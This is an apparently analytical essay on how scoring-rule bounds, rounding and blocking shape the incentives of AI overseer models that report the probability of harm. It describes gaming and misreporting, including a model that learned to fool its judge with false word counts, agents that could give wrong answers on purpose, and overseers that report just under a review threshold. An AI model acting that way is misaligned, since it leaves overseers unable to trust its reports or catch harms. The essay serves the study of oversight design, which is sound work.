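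Without division, the Brier-trained model did slightly better on both scores, including the log score that the other model was trained on. This is weak evidence against the log reward, because the log-trained model produced 13 unusable forecasts and the Brier-trained model 3, and those ten extra failures account for roughly 0.017 of the 0.027 gap in log score. The comparison also changes the scoring rule and the floor together, so the floor's effect can't be isolated. A floor that distorts beliefs only up to 0.27% would also barely change averages over all forecasts.

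### Whole percentages

None of these experiments varies ε alone, so none isolates its effect on what a trained model reports. *Rewarding Doubt* uses one clip and *AlphaBet* uses one floor, both at 0.001, while Tan and colleagues vary the weight on the log score. The incentives can still be calculated, and they depend heavily on which numbers a model can report.

Suppose a model can report only whole percentages, and the log score has a floor at 0.001. If the model reports 0%, it scores ln 0.001 when the event happens and zero when it doesn't. If it reports 1%, it scores ln 0.01 or ln 0.99. The two reports have the same expected score when

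p × (ln 0.01 − ln 0.001) = (1 − p) × (−ln 0.99),

which gives a belief of about 0.43%. Below that, the model should say 0%. Under the pure log score it should never say 0% unless the event is impossible. The table gives the same calculation for other rules.

| Rule | Beliefs for which 0% is the best report |
|---|---|
| Log, unbounded | None above zero |
| Log, floored or clipped at 0.000001 | Below 0.11% |
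| Log, report clipped at 0.001 | Below 0.39% |
| Log, score floored at 0.001 | Below 0.43% |
| Brier | Below 0.50% |
| Log, with c% counted as (c + 0.5)/101 | Below 0.90% |
| Log, report clipped at 0.01 | Below 1.44%, tied with 1% |
| Log, score floored at 0.01 | Below 2.70% |

When reports are limited to whole percentages, the improper floor at 0.001 leads a model to report 0% slightly less often than the strictly proper Brier score does. Anyone who reads "0%" as "less than half a percent" will not be misled by either rule. The distinction between clipping and flooring matters a great deal in theory, but it moves the switching point between 0% and 1% by only 0.04 percentage points.

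With a floor at 0.01, a model trained to its optimum would never report 1% or 2%. Its reports would jump from 0% to 3%.

Letting the model report tenths of a percent removes much of the rounding under a proper rule. It does not help under the floor at 0.001, because a model whose belief is below 0.27% still scores best by reporting 0%, so it would have no reason to report 0.1% or 0.2%.

A model may also learn to report 0% because it has seen too few rare events. When an event doesn't happen, a lower report scores at least as well under every rule in the table, so only events that happen push the report up. If a model trains on 300 questions, each about an event with a 0.2% chance, there is a 55% chance that none of the events happens. In that case, 0% gets the best average score on those questions even under the unbounded log score, because the infinite penalty for reporting 0% on an event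 that happens is never applied.

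## What follows for AI overseers and for eliciting honest answers?

An AI overseer is a model that reports the probability that another system's output is wrong or harmful. Serious harms are rare, so most of its useful reports lie close to 0%, where clips and floors take effect. A bound that hardly matters for rain forecasts can remove an overseer's incentive to report different probabilities for a dangerous action and a routine one.

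### A hundred thousand actions

Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions in a day. Of these, 1,000 are risky, each with a 2% chance of causing harm, and the other 99,000 are routine, each with a 0.001% chance. On average, the risky actions would cause about 20 harms and the routine ones about one. The overseer can tell the two kinds apart, and it gives whichever report has the best expected score. The last column shows how much the overseer's expected total score worsens if it reports 0% for every risky action.

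| Score | Best report, risky | Best report, routine | Cost of reporting 0% for all risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, score floored at 1% | 0% | 0% | −5.9 (a gain) |
| Log, report clipped at 5% | Any from 0% to 5% | Any from 0% to 5% | 0 |
| Log, report clipped at 1% | 2% | Any from 0% to 1% | 3.9 |
| Log, report clipped at 0.0001% | 2% | 0.001% | 178 |
| Brier | 2% | 0.001% | 0.4 |

A floor at 1% rewards the overseer for reporting 0% whenever it believes the probability of harm is below about 2.7%, so it reports 0% for all 100,000 actions. If people have time to review 1,000 of them, they have to choose at random and can expect to catch 0.2 of the 21 harms. With honest reports, they would review the risky actions and expect to catch 20.

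Clipping the report at 1% keeps routine and risky actions distinct, although the overseer could report anything up to 1% for a routine action. Clipping at 5% removes that distinction. The overseer might still report honestly, but it would score just as well by reporting 4% for the routine actions and 0% for the risky ones, which would lead reviewers to check the wrong actions.

### How low the clip has to be

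Clipping removes the weight on users whose decision threshold is below ε, so ε has to be lower than the lowest probability at which anyone would act. Call that probability a. Setting ε just below a is not enough, because the penalty for hiding a risk of a would be close to zero. For small probabilities, an overseer that believes a and reports 0% adds roughly

a × (ln(a/ε) − 1 + ε/a)

to its expected loss under report clipping. With a floor on the score, the last term disappears.

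| ε as a share of a | Cost of reporting 0%, clipped | Cost of reporting 0%, floored |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | −1.00a |
| One half | 0.19a | −0.31a |
| One tenth | 1.40a | 1.30a |
| One hundredth | 3.62a | 3.61a |

A sensible upper limit for ε is a/10. At that value, the penalty for hiding the risk is larger than a, and it matters little whether the designer clips the report or floors the score.

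The value of a depends on costs. If a review costs $5 and prevents a harm that would cost $50,000, any action with a risk above 0.01% is worth reviewing. The designer should then set ε at 0.001% or lower. Several papers in earlier sections use a bound of 0.1%, which would be a hundred times too high here.

Some risks that developers want to measure are even smaller. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some queries produce a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies failures with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

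### Wrong records and too few harms

Errors in the records are a reason to choose a larger ε. Suppose the people who check for harm wrongly record one for 0.1% of harmless actions. The routine actions would then produce about 99 false harms and one real one, and the best report for these actions under the unclipped log score would rise from 0.001% to 0.101%. That is about ten times the threshold for a $5 review, so the reviewers would have to check every action. A clip at 0.1% would limit the influence of the false records, but it would also give every report below 0.1% the same score.

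When the error rate is above the lowest action threshold, no value of ε solves both problems, and the designer has to correct the records. In this example, the records list about 121 harms. Rechecking all the recorded harms would leave about 21, but it would not find harms that the checkers missed.

The number of confirmed harms limits what the overseer can learn, however low ε is. A frequency estimated from k harms has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, which is 22% for the risky actions and 100% for the routine ones. Estimating the routine risk to within 20% would take about 25 harms, or 2.5 million actions. There is also a 37% chance that none of the day's 99,000 routine actions causes harm, and the overseer would then learn from that day's records to report 0% for them.

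*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about sampling. If an event's probability is far below 1/n, its observed frequency in n samples is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that training a separate model to spot the warning signs is also a hard rare-event problem, because rare-event data give that model little direct supervision.

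*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* finds more harms with the same number of samples by sampling from a different model that misbehaves more often, then reweighting the results. A simpler kind of reweighting can reduce the clip's effect on small probabilities. If a developer trains the overseer on every recorded harm but only one in a hundred harmless actions, the odds of harm in the training data are a hundred times too high. Dividing the reported odds by 100 corrects this. A clip at 1% during training then becomes a clip at about 0.01% in use, so the developer can keep a mild bound on the training loss and still distinguish small risks.

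### Which mistakes cost more

When two overseers are both imperfect, the scoring rule determines which kind of error counts as worse. If the true risk is small, the log score's expected penalty for a tenfold overestimate is nearly five times its penalty for a tenfold underestimate. Under the Brier score, it is a hundred times as large. Honest reporting is still optimal under both rules, but a developer who uses either to choose between flawed overseers will tend to pick the one that underestimates.

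Parulekar and Liu designed a loss for developers who need accurate estimates of small probabilities. Its threshold weight is (t + ε)^(−α), where a larger α puts more weight on small thresholds. When α is above 1.5, the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates by the same factor. The shift ε keeps the loss finite for an estimate of zero. The loss is strictly proper because the weight is positive everywhere. Their rule of thumb for ε is 0.01 times the smallest probability of interest, divided by the largest relative error expected. For risks down to one in 100,000 and errors of up to tenfold, ε would be one in 100 million.

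Parulekar and Liu compared ways of estimating how often small language models produce a particular token, and found that the best method depended on how the loss weighted underestimates and overestimates. Their own method beat the strongest alternative on two of three models when the loss treated both errors about equally, and nearly tied on the third. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, the alternative could win because it tended to overestimate.

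Their loss compares each estimate with a known probability. If it were applied to recorded outcomes, with α at 2 and ε at one in 100 million, it would give a penalty of about 100 million to a report of 0% on an event that happened, so a single false record would determine the result of the whole comparison.

### How researchers score judges and agents

Recent tests of AI judges show how a bound can hide differences between near-certain forecasts. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* combines votes from 38 to 174 judges on each of four benchmarks. It clips probabilities at 0.1% and 99.9%, so the lowest possible loss is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001. One method for combining votes scored exactly 0.001 on all four benchmarks. The paper calls that result degenerate and attributes it to memorized calibration data, but an excellent judge panel would have received the same score.

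The paper's other losses are also surprisingly close to the bound. On the benchmark JudgeBench, the full panel picked the right answer 74% of the time before calibration. After calibration, its average log loss was 0.016, which is possible only if at least 97% of its reports fell on the right side of 50%. Calibration mostly rescales the panel's confidence, which could hardly improve accuracy that much unless the right answer nearly always had the same label in the data. Then the calibrator could do well by reporting almost 100% every time. These losses are therefore weak evidence that a panel of judges can recognize its own rare mistakes.

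Tests on AI agents use a much lower clip. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* had Gemma 4 31B state, at every step of a task, the probability that it would eventually succeed. The model succeeded on 44% of 201 completed customer-service tasks from the benchmark Tau2-Bench, but its stated probabilities clustered around 90%, 95% and 100%. The table compares these reports with a recalibrated version and with reporting the overall success rate every time. The beta loss is the bounded rule from section 4 with α = 2 and β = 4.

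| Reports | Log score, clipped at 0.0001% | Brier loss | Beta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | −6.351 | 0.543 | 0.0093 |
| Recalibrated | −0.679 | 0.243 | 0.0074 |
| Constant 44% | −0.687 | 0.247 | 0.0076 |

The stated confidence scores worst under all three rules. It does nine times worse than the constant report under the log score, about twice as badly under the Brier score and 22% worse under the beta rule. The log score figure depends heavily on ε, because a claim of 100% on a failed task receives a penalty of 13.8 with this clip and would receive 6.9 with a clip at 0.1%. Anyone who publishes such a figure should also publish ε.

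The clip also affected the recalibration. On the log-odds scale the researchers used, 95% is 2.9 and a clipped 100% is 13.8, so they had to rescale the data to keep the gap from dominating the fit. The recalibration turned stated confidences of 90%, 95% and 100% into 33%, 34% and 47%.

These results matter to overseers because an agent that claims 100% success is reporting a 0% chance of failure. Section 4 showed that the beta rule is weak near 0%, but it is even weaker near 100%. Under this rule, an agent that rounds a 2% chance of failure down to zero adds less than a billionth to its expected loss.

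How coarsely a model rounds its probabilities can also matter more than the bound. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) examined a model trained with the Brier-based reward of Damani and colleagues. All its stated confidences were multiples of 0.1, although the prompt allowed any number of decimals. An overseer limited to those multiples would score best under the Brier rule by reporting 0% for any risk below 5%, so it would report 0% for both the risky and routine actions. Asking for odds such as "1 in 10,000" might help.

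### Abstention penalties

Developers can also reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", which makes guessing the best strategy. It proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer then earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with a chance p of being right expects

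p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering, so it should answer only if p is above t.

The penalty grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 100%, which tempts designers to cap it. A cap of C lowers every threshold above C/(1 + C) to that value.

| Stated threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Actual threshold if the cap is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 75% | 3 | 75% |
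| 90% | 9 | 90% |
| 99% | 99 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 90% |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.) Suppose a user asks for 99% confidence and the model is 95% sure. Without the cap, answering would lose 4 points on average, so the model abstains. With the cap, answering would gain 0.5 points on average, so the model answers and is wrong five times as often as the user was willing to accept.

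He and colleagues bound the penalty without moving the confidence threshold, t, by multiplying every reward by 1 − t. A right answer then earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. At a threshold of 99%, a right answer earns 0.01 and a wrong one loses 0.99, so the model still breaks even when its chance of being right is exactly 99%. Scaling preserves the threshold because it shrinks gains and losses in proportion, which capping does not.

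The scaling makes training harder, however. When He and colleagues used the full scaling from the start, the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. Without scaling, it learned to distinguish thresholds, but its behavior fluctuated sharply. They therefore increased the scaling gradually during training. They also had to stop dividing rewards by their spread within each group of responses, because most groups contained at most two different rewards, and the division gave a penalty of 9 the same effect as a penalty of 1. Other researchers had earlier kept the division, and their model's behavior didn't change with the threshold.

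The trained models follow the threshold only approximately. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. It fell short of 90% largely because of obscure factual questions. A 30-billion-parameter model missed its targets by an average of 8 percentage points when each of the eight benchmarks counted equally, but by only 0.1 points when all the questions were pooled. Training used thresholds up to 90%, where the unscaled penalty is 9, and testing went no higher than 95%. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained this way can learn to follow the 99% or 99.9% thresholds that matter for serious harms.

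Tan and colleagues prove that adding up the abstention rewards over all thresholds, with any positive weight, gives a reward for stated confidence under which honesty is optimal. He and colleagues show that adding up their scaled version gives exactly half the reward that Damani and colleagues use. But if the penalty is capped at 9, any model more than 90% sure should report 100%. Raising the stated confidence from 95% to 96%, for example, adds 0.01 to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts 0.09 if it is wrong. This increases the expected reward whenever the model is more than 90% sure, and so does every further increase up to 100%.

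Other training methods avoid the question of a cap by fixing the penalty for wrong answers. TruthRL, which He and colleagues describe, uses a penalty of 1, so the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. Both methods use bounded scores, which do no harm as long as users want the confidence threshold that the bound implies.

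### Outcomes that nobody checks

As section 5 showed, a proper score rewards reporting the probability that the scorer will record an event. If checkers find only 30% of harms, the report with the best expected score for an action with a 2% risk of harm is 0.6%. For a harm that nobody would detect, it is 0%.

Overseers create a version of this problem when they block actions, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done. Suppose the system blocks any action that the overseer reports as having a risk of 1% or more, and scores only the actions that go ahead. The log score is never positive, so an honest report of 0.5% has an expected score of −0.03, while a report of 1% is never scored and so gets 0. The overseer therefore gets the best score by blocking everything. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* warns that its method for unfinished tasks fails when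 a monitor stops a task because it looks likely to fail, and suggests weighting the observed cases to make up for the missing ones.

In this example, the developer could let a random tenth of the blocked actions run in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the system where they can do no damage, and multiply their scores by ten. Each blocked action then has the same expected score as if the developer had checked it, so honest reporting is optimal again. This works only if the sandbox reveals the harms that would have happened outside it.

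An allow-or-block version of the abstention reward needs no information about blocked actions. If t is the highest acceptable risk, the overseer earns t for allowing a harmless action, loses 1 − t for allowing a harmful one, and gets 0 for blocking. If the overseer believes an action has probability p of being harmful, its expected reward for allowing it is t − p, so it should allow the action only if p is below t. The loss never exceeds 1, however small t is.

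With the threshold t at 0.01%, an overseer that blocks the 1,000 risky actions and allows the rest earns an expected 8.9 points over the day, compared with 0 for blocking everything and a loss of 11 for allowing everything. The drawback is that the developer has to choose t in advance and learns only whether each action's risk is above or below it. And if checkers wrongly record harm for 0.1% of harmless actions, blocking everything again becomes the best strategy.

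### Other stakes in the report

Honesty is optimal under a proper score only if the forecaster gains nothing else from the report. Suppose users dislike alarms, and training subtracts 0.04 times the reported probability from the score. Under the Brier score, the best report for a 2% risk falls to 0%. Under the log score, it falls only to about 1.9%, because the log score penalizes understating small risks much more steeply.

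Training an agent on its forecasts of its own success gives it an incentive to make the forecasts easier by changing what it does, such as by deliberately giving wrong answers. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* recommends using its score to train a separate predictor while the agent's behavior stays fixed, and advises against using the score alone to reward the agent.

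OpenAI has tried to separate the reward for honesty from the reward for the task by training models to confess. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a proof of concept in which a model reports whether it broke instructions or took unintended shortcuts. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company's researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line". The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward it earned on the original task, even if it cheated.

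In one experiment, OpenAI used the same weak model to judge both the task and the confession. The trained model learned to fool the judge about the task, for example by writing false word counts beside its sentences, and the judge became worse at noticing broken instructions. But the confessions rose to nearly 100% accuracy. OpenAI attributes this to how easily a judge can verify a fault once the model has pointed it out. That explanation applies to faults the model knows about and the judge can confirm, and it gives less reason to trust the model when it denies a fault.

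When a judge marks a confession only as honest or dishonest, the scoring also creates a threshold below which the model does best to deny a fault. If false confessions and false denials are penalized equally, that threshold is a 50% probability of fault. For the model to admit to a 2% chance of having caused harm, a correct admission would need at least 49 times the reward of a correct denial. Asking the model for a probability and scoring it with a proper rule would remove the need to choose that ratio.

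Keeping the task reward separate removes the overseer's stake in the outcome during training, but that stake can return when developers use the reports to decide which actions to block. Suppose reviewers block any action with a reported risk of 1% or more, and the overseer gains something if an action with a 2% risk goes ahead. It only needs to report just under 1%, not 0%. That lowers its average score by only 0.0039 under the log score, however low ε is, or 0.0001 under the Brier score. To outweigh a gain of one point, the developer would have to multiply the log score by about 256. A single recorded harm after a report of just under 1% would then lose the overseer nearly 1,200 points, even if the record is false.
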